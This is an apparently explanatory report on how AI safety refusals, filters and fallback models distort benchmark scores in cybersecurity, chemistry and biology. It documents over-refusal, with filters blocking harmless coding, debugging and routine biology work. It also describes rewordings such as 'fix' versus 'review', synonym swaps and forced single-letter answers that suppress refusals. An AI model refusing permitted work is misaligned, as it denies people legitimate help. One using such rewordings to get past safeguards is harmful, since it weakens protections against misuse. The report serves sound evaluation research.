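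The ProgramBench count comes from *交白卷也排第一？* ("First place even with a blank exam paper?", 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. According to AI Beat (2026), the benchmark's makers work at Meta, Stanford and Harvard. Meta competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic itself confirms that its cybersecurity filter blocks this kind of task.

| Test | What the model must do | Blocked for Fable 5 |
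|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its compiled version | All 200 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser component | 407 of 410 runs |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete coding tasks at a command line | 20.9% of runs |
| Endor Labs' test | Repair known security flaws in source code | None of 200 tasks |

### A test that Fable 5 refused completely

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only a compiled program, which computers can run but people can't easily read, and its documentation. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and no tools for turning the compiled program back into code. The programs range from small text utilities to the database SQLite. More than 248,000 automated checks compare the new programs' behaviour with that of the originals.

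How much refusals lower a score depends on what counts as success. Anthropic excluded 34 tasks with unreliable checks and reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, passed 84% to 93% of the checks on the other 166. By that measure, Fable 5 loses its entire score by refusing everything. A stricter measure counts only the programs that an agent rebuilds completely. According to 机器之心, every leading model scored 0% on the benchmark when it appeared in May 2026. If a model can't complete any of the programs, refusing them all doesn't lower its score on the stricter measure.

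Fable 5 answered none of the benchmark's questions, so the test alone can't support any rank for it. According to 机器之心, the leaderboard ranked it first based on its results on other tests, and readers objected that a model that answered nothing should get no points. Ranking it first was still a reasonable guess, because Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about five points at both ends of the range in Anthropic's runs.

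### Exploit tests with and without a substitute

Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on four offensive cybersecurity tests in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to Opus 4.8. The filters stopped the model from making any progress. VibeCodeHQ (2026), a small technology blog, gives the scores from Anthropic's chart, and Anthropic's system card adds Opus 4.8's results on two of the tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, without fallback |
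|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 (turning known browser crashes into exploits) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws from a description) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 38.7% | not given | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz (finding flaws and starting to exploit them) | 24.0% | not given | 0% |

Judging by Mythos 5's scores, the deflation is about 88 points on Firefox 147 and 84 on CyberGym.

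With the fallback on, Fable 5 would score about the same as Opus 4.8, which is less than six points below Mythos 5 on CyberGym but almost 80 points below it on Firefox 147. The filter stopped all progress on both tests, but a reader who saw only the fallback scores would think the filter had little effect on CyberGym. Anthropic did not try to bypass the safeguards in these runs, so the results reflect ordinary use.

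A blocked run can still earn points. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 stages, and a run may last up to 300 turns. Fable 5's filter acted after 27 turns on average, by which time the model could have completed some early stages. Anthropic gives no ExploitBench score for Fable 5, so the size of the loss is unknown, but it could be smaller than one would expect from a 99% refusal rate. The loss can't be much more than 10 stages per run, because Mythos 5 averaged 10.4 stages in uninterrupted attempts.

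### When a fifth of the runs change hands

Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times, for 445 runs. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, between Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and Mythos 5 at 88.0%. In 93 of the runs (20.9%), Opus 4.8 took over the task after a refusal.

Fable 5's published score is only 3.7 points below Mythos 5's, but it includes 93 runs that Opus 4.8 finished. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on those runs at its usual rate, it contributed about 17 of Fable 5's 84 points. Counting the runs as failures would leave Fable 5 with about 67%, which would mean refusals lowered its score by about 21 points. Without any assumption about Opus 4.8's success rate, Fable 5's own score is between 63.4% and 79.1%, so refusals lowered it by between 9 and 25 points.

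Terminal-Bench's leaderboard doesn't show how often this happened. It lists Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in another agent program, Terminus 2, both from runs by the Terminal-Bench team. GPT-5.5 is first with 83.4%, 0.3 points above Fable 5's higher score. That lead is far smaller than the stated uncertainty of about two points, and even a few blocked runs could account for it.

A more recent listing, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 91.4% on the same test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. It is slightly clearer because it labels the result "Default Fallback", which indicates that a second model may have produced some of the answers, but it doesn't give the share.

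The filter seems to have made little difference on ordinary bug-fixing. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Opus 4.8 scored only 69.2%, so Fable 5 would have scored noticeably lower if the filter had handed many tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The same model after a filter change

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its launch and restored it in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made training data to AI developers, then repeated its software engineering test, APEX-SWE. Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed.

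Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable 5's June result. If the blocked tasks were typical, a 10-point fall means that the classifier passed about half of all tasks to Opus 4.8. This method is rough. For Terminal-Bench, it gives a refusal rate of 70%, more than three times the recorded 20.9%, partly because the models' scores there are so close that chance has a large effect.

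Fable 5's debugging score changed much more on BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, falling from 86.2 to 25.9 after a filter change. If Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked tasks instead, it would have had to do very badly on them to cause such a fall, so the benchmark probably counted blocked tasks as failures. If so, and if all tasks carry equal weight on a 100-point scale, the new filter blocked at least 60% of the debugging tasks. The difference from Mercor's result could therefore come from the scoring rule as much as from the tasks.

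### Repairing flaws without a refusal

In Endor Labs' test, an agent must repair a known security flaw in real software without breaking anything else. Compagna inspected Fable 5's Claude Code conversations and found no refusals, blocked-model errors or cybersecurity flags on any of the 200 tasks.

This check could have missed a switch to Opus 4.8 if it covered only the conversation text. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. However, Compagna looked for signs of blocking because other users had complained of it, and Endor Labs has no obvious reason to hide refusals by another company's model.

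Fable 5's score was nevertheless mediocre. It kept the software working in 59.8% of tasks and passed the security checks in only 19.0%. Fifteen runs hit the 40-minute time limit, more than for any other combination of model and agent program that Endor Labs had tested. Compagna found 38 cases of cheating, mostly fixes the model had memorised in training, and excluded them from the main scores.

A week later, Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reported that scores on the same tasks rose to 72.6% and 29% with a different agent program, Cursor. The first round had no refusals, so they can't explain its lower scores. Changing the agent program alone can thus move a security score by 10 points, which is more than refusals lowered the average configuration's score on BioSecBench-Function.

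### What separates blocked tasks from allowed ones

The exploit tests require the model to attack flaws in real software, while Endor Labs' test requires it to repair such flaws. Anthropic says it aims to block work that uses skills more useful to attackers than to defenders. That includes writing an exploit but not fixing a known flaw.

Searching for unknown software flaws could help either defenders or attackers, so Anthropic uses the form of the software as a guide to which searches to allow. Defenders usually have a program's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but the model's filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs.

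The filter has to rely on such clues because it works from the model's internal activity and the conversation, neither of which reliably shows who is asking or why. That is why it blocked ProgramBench, whose agents study a compiled program to work out what it does. They aren't looking for flaws and have no decompiler, but their work resembles the reverse engineering that often comes before an attack. 机器之心 similarly complains that the filter treats a basic exercise in programming and security research as an analysis of malicious software.

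Task length may matter as well. Anthropic weighted the filter's training data towards long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible. That would help explain why the filter let through short exam questions on computer security.

A cleaner test of whether purpose affects refusals would use the same flaws for attack and repair. Vals AI has built a benchmark close to this. In one half, the agent must produce a file that makes a flawed program crash. In the other, it receives such a file and must repair the source code. A large difference in refusals between the halves would suggest that purpose matters but would not prove it, because the agent gets a compiled program only in the attack half.

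Filters also treat these categories differently from one model to the next. Anthropic sampled real requests, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1's filter still acted on every offensive test Anthropic tried. Repeating the June tests would therefore probably produce higher scores on defensive work and the same zeros on exploits.

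### Capture-the-flag and government tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must get into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Models were already refusing tasks in security tests before Fable 5's filter. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3 Opus would stop halfway through a problem and cite ethical concerns, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a command-line task because it involved preparing code for an attack.

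Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how such refusals could affect a risk rating. The lab tested 18 models on Cybench, a widely used set of cybersecurity challenges, and proposed an early warning for any model with a safety score below 0.6. No model scored that low. The lab attributed the unsolved challenges to poor tool use and the difficulty of the harder challenges, but any refusals counted as unsolved would also have made the models look safer. The rating is now out of date, because models have improved greatly since July 2025.

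Anthropic no longer runs Cybench because its recent models solve nearly all of it. These models would almost certainly have solved any challenge they refuse, so refusals lower their scores by roughly the refusal rate. The loss is less certain on harder tests, where a model might have failed anyway.

Government evaluators have moved to longer exercises, in which an agent attacks a whole simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic quotes its findings. The model completed an exercise on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It never completed one on an industrial control system, which the earlier Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

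The published findings don't include refusal counts. With ten attempts, a single refusal can lower the success rate by 10 percentage points. The fall from three successes to none could easily be chance, but refusals could also have contributed.

Earlier work counted refusals directly but reported no test scores to compare them with. In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they sound like requests for help with a cyberattack. Many models answered most of these requests while still refusing most of the harmful ones. The rate measures how useful a model is to people who work in security, but it doesn't measure how many points the model would lose on Cybench or CyberGym, whose tasks are different and often do involve attacks.

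### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. The clearest signs of points lost to refusals come from Fable 5's results on ordinary science exams, which don't test hazardous knowledge.

Shanghai AI Lab's report is more relevant because it covers both what models know about hazardous chemistry and how often they refuse to share it. The lab measured knowledge with the chemistry part of WMDP, the safety questions in the chemistry benchmark ChemBench, and a toxicity prediction test. It measured refusals on two separate sets of harmful requests, SOSBench-Chemistry and Chemical HarmfulQA. It then plotted accuracy against refusal and found that models with similar knowledge refused at very different rates.

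This comparison doesn't measure how much refusals lower scores, because the refusals and the scores come from different questions. The refusal rate on a set of harmful requests doesn't show how many knowledge questions a model refused, or how many of those it would have got right. A model might refuse nearly every request to help make a poison but answer every multiple-choice question about which chemicals are poisonous.

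Suppose that two models each score 70% on the knowledge questions, but one refuses 90% of the harmful requests and the other refuses 20%. If refusals count as wrong answers, the first model can't have refused 90% of the knowledge questions too, because it would have scored at most 10%. Its score of 70% means that it refused at most 30% of them. Refusals could still have lowered either model's score by up to 30 points, so equal scores don't show that the models have equal knowledge. If both had answered every question, the first might have scored 90% and the second still only 70%.

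Refusals also mean different things on the two kinds of question. The lab hopes that models will decline harmful requests, and no right answer is lost when they do, but declining a knowledge question leaves a gap in the evidence about what the model knows. The lab's plot is useful for judging how a released model would respond to someone who openly asks for help with a chemical weapon. It is less useful for judging what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. That matters for the 13 of the 18 models that were open-weight, because anyone could download and retrain them.

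Another limitation is that the results are old. The lab finished testing on 10 July 2025, and the newest models it tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The broad chemistry filter that disrupted the science exams was introduced with Fable 5 eleven months later. Refusal rates from the earlier models, even on the same harmful requests, are therefore a poor guide to how often a filtered model would now be blocked on ChemBench or WMDP.

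The lab assessed chemical and biological risk together and could not rule out that most of the models had entered its "yellow zone", where a developer should add protections and control the release. Undetected refusals on the knowledge questions would strengthen that conclusion.

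## Multiple-choice, open-ended and agent tasks

A request for help making a poison is more dangerous than a multiple-choice question about poisons, but it also requires the model to write more. The amount a model has to write seems to affect whether it refuses, even when the content stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models the questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with and without the answer options. One model refused about 10% of the time without the options and almost never with them.

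On a multiple-choice test, how much refusals lower the score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answers, because one common method can't record a refusal.

### Two ways to run WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 four-option questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version Epifantsev and colleagues used has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most sensitive details.

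A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Li and colleagues scored WMDP by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D and taking the most likely letter as the model's answer, so the model never wrote a reply.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to "I" (the start of "I can't help with that"), 6% to B, 2% to A, and 1% each to C and D. This method records B, the most likely of the four options. A refusal can't appear in the results, however likely it was, unless one of the options is itself a refusal.

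Evaluators can instead let the model write a reply and extract the answer letter from the text. The same model would then decline and usually score zero. Evaluators often have to use this method for commercial models because many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring by written replies with scoring by the probabilities of the answer letters on six open-weight models. When Llama 2 7B wrote its replies, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so it failed that subject completely. Scoring by probabilities still produced an answer to each question. Across the whole of MMLU, however, its written replies scored higher, at 41.0% against 34.9%, and the two methods disagreed on about half of the questions. If a model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure", the letter it ranks highest as a first word may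 not be the answer it goes on to give. The disagreement was much smaller for the strongest model, Mixtral, which scored 66.3% by written replies and 65.9% by probabilities.

Safety training could also affect scores based on probabilities, by changing how the model ranks the answer letters. Li and colleagues had a related worry about "unlearning", a method of deleting hazardous knowledge from a model. It reduced one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model might have kept the knowledge without using it in its answers. To check, they trained a simple classifier to find the right answers in the model's internal activity. It did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the knowledge was no longer easy to extract.

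### How a grading script can hide a refusal

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40. It gets about 10 of the guesses right, for a score of about 70%. When it has to write its replies, it refuses 20 of the questions, 12 that it can answer and 8 that it would have guessed on. The refusals make it lose about 14 right answers, 12 from the questions it can answer and about 2 from lucky guesses.

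| Scoring rule | Right answers | Score | Refusals visible in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the four letters | 70 of 100 | 70% | None |
| Count a reply without a letter as wrong | 56 of 100 | 56% | Only if someone reads the replies |
| Pick a random letter when the reply has none | 61 of 100 | 61% | None |
| Leave refusals out | 56 of 80 | 70% | 20 |

Replacing each refusal with a random letter hides refusals most thoroughly. If the model refused all 100 four-option questions, random letters would give about 25%, which is what a model with no knowledge would get by guessing. Counting the refusals as wrong would give 0%, so far below the guessing level that the evaluator would know something had gone wrong.

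A script that searches carelessly for the answer letter can cause the same problem. If it accepts the first standalone capital A, B, C or D, it will read "A question like this is unsafe to answer" as a choice of A. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested ways of extracting answers from models' replies to opinion questions. Simple text matching was right only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier they trained on hand-labelled replies.

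The prompt can also let a model decline without appearing to refuse. LAB-Bench's template, which *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reproduces, requires a single letter between two tags, even if the model is unsure. One option is always "Insufficient information to answer the question". A model that would otherwise refuse for safety reasons could pick this option, and the log would show an ordinary answer.

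Models do choose the option to decline when they are uncertain. In the EMBL project, a model that had to rely on retrieved documents chose it whenever the documents were off-topic. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a similar finding from BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, where leading models scored close to chance when they were allowed to decline. If a model often declined on a hazardous-domain benchmark, an evaluator could not tell whether it was uncertain or declining out of caution.

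OpenAI deals with the problem by publishing two scores for a private multiple-choice test on the stages of creating a biological threat. Its models answer some of the questions with refusals or with "safe completions", which give only partial help. OpenAI reports the actual score and the score the model would have had if all these replies had been correct. The second score is the worst-case upper bound, which would be 76% in the example above. But OpenAI excluded refusals when it compared its models with experts, who scored 80%. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above them, at 81.67%. The upper bound would be the safer figure for concluding that a model is less capable than an expert.

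Guessing hardly helps on multiple-response questions, but caution can lower the score. Under the exact-match rule, a model that leaves out one correct statement because it sounds dangerous gets no marks for the question, and the log shows a wrong answer instead of a refusal.

### Why written answers should draw more refusals

A multiple-choice question already includes the hazardous fact and the model only selects it, whereas an open-ended question requires the model to state it. Safety training usually rewards or penalises a model for the content of its replies, and a one-letter answer has very little content to penalise.

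The training examples may matter too. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn what a safe reply to an open-ended question looks like without learning to recognise harm in other formats.

This is hard to test by comparing scores, because open-ended questions are usually harder even when no model would refuse them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five models 50 ordinary MMLU questions in both formats, and they scored 9.2 points higher on the multiple-choice versions. Guessing alone could explain that difference only if the models knew no more than 63% of the answers. The options may also have given them hints.

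OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones, which it calls harder and more realistic. All the models in its GPT-5.5 report scored below the expert baseline of 54% on these. OpenAI published neither refusal rates nor multiple-choice scores for the same questions, so it is unclear whether refusals account for any of the shortfall.

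### The same questions in both formats

Epifantsev and colleagues ran the most direct test on hazardous material. They removed the answer options from all 3,668 WMDP questions and reworded the 830 that didn't make sense without them. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times, and identified refusals using a list of typical phrases.

| Model | Open-ended replies | Refusals | Refusal rate | Refusals in multiple-choice |
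|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36,680 | 3,713 | 10.1% | Near zero |
| Qwen3-8B | 29,344 | 375 | 1.3% | Near zero |

The near-zero refusal rates are a real finding, because the scoring method could detect refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at the most likely next token out of the whole vocabulary and counted a refusal whenever it wasn't one of the four answer letters.

The experiment also gives a rare estimate of how well models can answer the questions they refuse. In multiple-choice form, the models did about as well on the questions they had refused as on the others. Guessing hides part of any difference, since an 8-point gap in the share of questions a model can answer without guessing becomes a 6-point gap in scores on a four-option test, but a large gap would still have shown. If Llama's written answers to the refused questions would also have been right about as often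 as its other answers, refusals would reduce its right answers on the open-ended version by roughly a tenth. This is only an estimate, because the study didn't grade the written answers.

The multiple-choice prompt added answer options and also told the model to reply with only a letter. To separate the effects of these two changes, Epifantsev and colleagues used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but got right in multiple-choice form. With the options but no instruction about the form of the answer, the probability that the reply would open like a refusal was about 50%. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 5%. The result held for three phrasings.

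The instruction to answer with only a letter therefore seems to matter more than the list of options. Wang, Ma and colleagues had found something similar on opinion questions, where stricter instructions about the answer generally led to fewer refusals. A multiple-choice test that lets the model reason in writing first might draw more refusals than one that allows only a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues turned Qwen's reasoning mode off, so their results don't show whether it does.

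Both models are also small, and neither ran behind a provider's filter. No comparable study of a leading commercial model seems to exist. VCT would suit such a study because its questions can be asked in several formats.

In an older comparison using less hazardous material, Wang, Teng and colleagues gave 14 models open-ended and multiple-choice safety questions on five topics, including privacy and fairness. A model passed an open-ended question if its reply was harmless, and a multiple-choice question if it picked the harmless option every time the options changed places. The models passed 95% of the open-ended questions on average, but only 51% of the multiple-choice ones. On 100 ordinary science questions, they averaged 82% and 76%, so general trouble with multiple-choice questions explains little of the gap.

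The stricter pass rule explains some of the difference, since one mistake was enough to fail a question. But a second experiment supports the idea that safety training in one format carries over poorly to another. After further training on the correct open-ended answers, two of the models passed every open-ended question, but on the multiple-choice versions one gained 12 points and the other lost 4.

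*Fake Alignment* tested whether models choose the safe option, which is different from refusing a question about hazardous science. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) came closer to testing refusal, and found that some of its 14 models refused harmful requests in open-ended form but selected a harmful option when a multiple-choice question offered only harmful ones. In all these studies, models were less cautious on multiple-choice questions, but only the WMDP study measured this on a hazardous-domain benchmark.

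### Filters that react to the topic

A provider's filter may cancel the advantage of multiple-choice questions. If the filter screens incoming requests, the same dangerous subject is present in both formats, and the answer options can add more alarming words. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked over a third of 120 school and university questions, even though the model only had to answer with a single letter.

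An experiment in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* shows the same thing with agents. LatchBio asked them only to judge whether a biology task should be accepted or refused, without doing it. Such a verdict reveals nothing hazardous, yet for GPT-5.5 in the agent program PI, the API filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could decide. The model itself turned down another 20%.

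OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more of HPCT, the multiple-response test on dangerous pathogens, than of the open-ended WCB, while GPT-5.5, with its filters off, refused more of WCB. This would fit with filters responding mainly to the topic and models partly to the format, but the evidence is weak because the two tests also cover different subjects.

Filters that check the model's output could make format matter again, because they can stop a long written answer halfway but have almost nothing to catch in a one-letter reply. The WMDP result is therefore a guide only to model-level refusals. A commercial model with an input filter may still lose many points on a multiple-choice test, nearly all of them to API-level blocks.

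### ABLE and refusals that earn points

A one-letter reply is either an answer or a refusal, but a single run of an agent task can contain both. SecureBio found this with ABLE, its test of whether agents can use specialised AI tools to design proteins. ABLE's nine tasks follow a design project from the first plan to the choice of the best designs, work that has both helpful and harmful uses. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* reports that, in the first published results, three of six leading models refused every task, so the test gave no information about their ability.

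SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times on each task with the biology filters off, so every refusal came from the model itself. The model refused often on most tasks, but on three of them its raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal.

| Task | How SecureBio graded it | What GPT-5.5 did after declining |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE0: plan the project | A rubric of necessary steps and useful details | Researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria |
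| ABLE2: prepare a file of the protein's structure | Comparison with a reference file | Kept working, sometimes until it had finished |
| ABLE5: choose a design tool | A list of acceptable tools | Named acceptable tools as general information |

A raw score above the non-refusal rate also shows the least credit that the refusals can have earned. If the model refuses a share r of its runs, the other runs can contribute at most 1 − r to the score, even if they are all perfect, so the average credit p on the refusals satisfies

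p ≥ (raw score − (1 − r)) / r.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of its runs and has a raw score of 45%. The answered runs can contribute at most 30 percentage points, so the refused runs must contribute at least 15, which is an average of at least 21% credit per refused run.

Scoring every refusal as zero would cut this model's score to 30% or less, even though the model had already supplied more of the answer than that. The all-attempts score is then too low even as a worst-case estimate of what the model can do. The raw score is a better lower bound because it counts everything the grader found correct.

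Every run of the planning task contained a refusal statement. The zero rule therefore gives 0%, there is no answered-only score because no runs remain, and the raw score comes entirely from runs with refusal statements. SecureBio's corrected figures leave out all runs with refusal statements, so they describe the model's skill when it cooperates fully, but not how much help a user would get from it.

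Raw scores can also overstate a model's capability. A reply that lists several tools is more likely to match an accepted answer than one that recommends a single tool. A plan for a harmless project may also meet many of the rubric's criteria without helping an attacker as much as a plan for the dangerous version would. An evaluator has to read these runs to see which parts of the answer would help with the dangerous version.

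The refusals on ABLE fit the idea that models decline more often when they have to write more of the hazardous content themselves. GPT-5.5 refused the high-level planning prompt, which asks for the longest written answer, and SecureBio found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol did too. However, that prompt also states the goal of the whole project, which could be enough to cause a refusal in any format. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could keep the stated goal and ask the model to choose between finished plans instead of writing one.

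## How the wording of a task changes refusal

Each benchmark question normally has only one wording. If another wording with the same right answer would change how often a model refuses, part of the model's score depends on how the test's writers happened to phrase the question. Researchers have looked for this effect by changing single words, adding context about the user, and asking models to judge a task instead of doing it.

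### Routine tasks and disguised hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal, which LatchBio and its partner American Wetware released in July 2026, has two sets of biology tasks for agents. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming terms such as "pathogen". The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and read like ordinary laboratory work, but each has a hazard hidden in an attached file. In one Routine task, the agent must propose small proteins that would bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. In one Red-Team task, the agent must help produce an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence shows that it is a toxin.

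Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 configurations three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the Routine tasks, which are legitimate research, more often than the Red-Team tasks, which contain disguised hazards.

Most of the refusals were API-level blocks, which helps explain this result. A filter on incoming requests runs before the agent has opened any files, so it can react to the word "toxin" in the antivenom task but can't detect a toxin that appears only as a sequence in an attachment.

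The refusal rates on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91 across the configurations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because it would also be high if some providers were stricter about all biology. The two sets also contain different tasks, and the experts who wrote the Red-Team set avoided obvious warning words, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording. Three models refused every sample of ABC-Bench's screening task even though its wording hid the purpose, so disguising a task doesn't always prevent refusal.

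### Doing a task and judging it

Those refusal rates come from the benchmark's "direct" framing, in which the agent receives the task as a normal request. In the "meta" framing, the agent must decide whether someone should accept or refuse the task, and choose its reasons from a fixed list.

GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks whether the model was asked to do them or to judge them. The model itself declined 4% when asked to do them and 20% when asked to judge them, so it seems to have been much stricter when judging. The comparison is approximate because the figures for doing the tasks may come from a different agent program.

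The meta framing may also have helped models identify real hazards. Under it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% under the direct framing. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters left few runs in which a model could either comply or refuse.

A similar change had a larger effect on requests for help with research misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that eight models refused 52% of requests to do something improper, but 88% of the same requests when they were reworded as questions about whether the action was acceptable. Some of this increase may come from how refusals were counted, because a grader could count a reply such as "no, that would mislead readers" as a refusal even though it answers the question.

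### "Review" and "fix"

The best-known example of wording changing a refusal involves computer code. In June 2026, Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, described an unpublished research paper that Anthropic had shared with her. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 software with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to "review" the code for security issues but agreed to "fix" it.

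The US government responded to the paper with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew access to both models. Moussouris and other security experts asked the government to lift the controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code.' The three little words behind the U.S. government decision*. Moussouris argued that fixing code is ordinary defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

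The two requests are not exact paraphrases, since one asks for a list of problems and the other for corrected code, but both require the model to find the flaw. Fable 5 could therefore score zero on one benchmark and normally on another, even if both used the same faulty programs. Fable 5 refused none of the 200 repair tasks in Endor Labs' test, which fits Moussouris's account. That account includes no refusal counts or scores, so it shows that wording can matter but not how often it does.

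### Trigger words and paraphrases

Early studies of wording mostly used harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, had 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench later used 80,000 and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Neither benchmark was designed to measure how many points models lose to refusals on a test of ability.

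In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real requests from students who were defending computer networks in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The words may not have caused the whole difference, because requests that contain them also tend to differ from the others in subject.

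Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of security terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. Refusals therefore seem to depend more on how closely the whole request resembles harmful content than on a list of forbidden words.

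Changing one word in a prompt can affect whether a model refuses it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight open-weight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points, so asking again does not alone explain the larger falls. A separate test used harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Adding an alarming but irrelevant word to these prompts led to a refusal rate 37 points higher than adding a neutral word did.

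Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should control their vocabulary. Their results may not apply to the leading commercial models, because the largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters and none ran behind a provider's filter. They also counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined but then answered anyway, though such a reply might not lose any points.

Rewording whole sentences can also change whether a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into paraphrases of the same request. They tested mostly older models and compared each refused prompt with similar ones that the model had accepted. They found that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how much their refusals depend on phrasing. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 6.3% of the prompts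 and GPT-4o mini refused 3.8%, but 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals counted as severe contradictions of its other decisions, compared with 6% of GPT-4o mini's.

### Context about the user

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused more often when users said they had permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall could be chance, since a model may answer a request on the second attempt that it refused on the first.

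Claims of legal authority also made small models refuse more in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Paraphrasing the claims sometimes changed the size of this effect but did not remove it. One model, Apertus, refused 34 of 200 requests with one version of a claim to be a lawyer and 57 with another.

Newer models vary more in how they respond to context. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of background, such as a university assignment or a job on a security team, to requests about real software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with 53.4% of the safe requests without added context and 37.0% to 50.7% with it. These percentages match a set of 73 requests, so the model complied with 2 to 12 fewer when context was added. A difference of two could easily be chance. Three of the five models hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became less likely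 to refuse risky requests.

In the study's main runs, provider filters and fallbacks caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the added context may have changed the filter's response rather than the model's.

### A small audit of biology refusals

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) gave five small open-weight models 75 biology prompts that ranged from harmless to close to hazardous. The prompts were direct, educational, role-play or obscurely worded. One model, Gemma 2, clearly refused none of them. The 22 most sensitive prompts named a category of hazard instead of making a plain request, and Gemma 2 gave hedged replies to all 22. When given 100 new, explicitly worded prompts, it refused 67 and answered 33.

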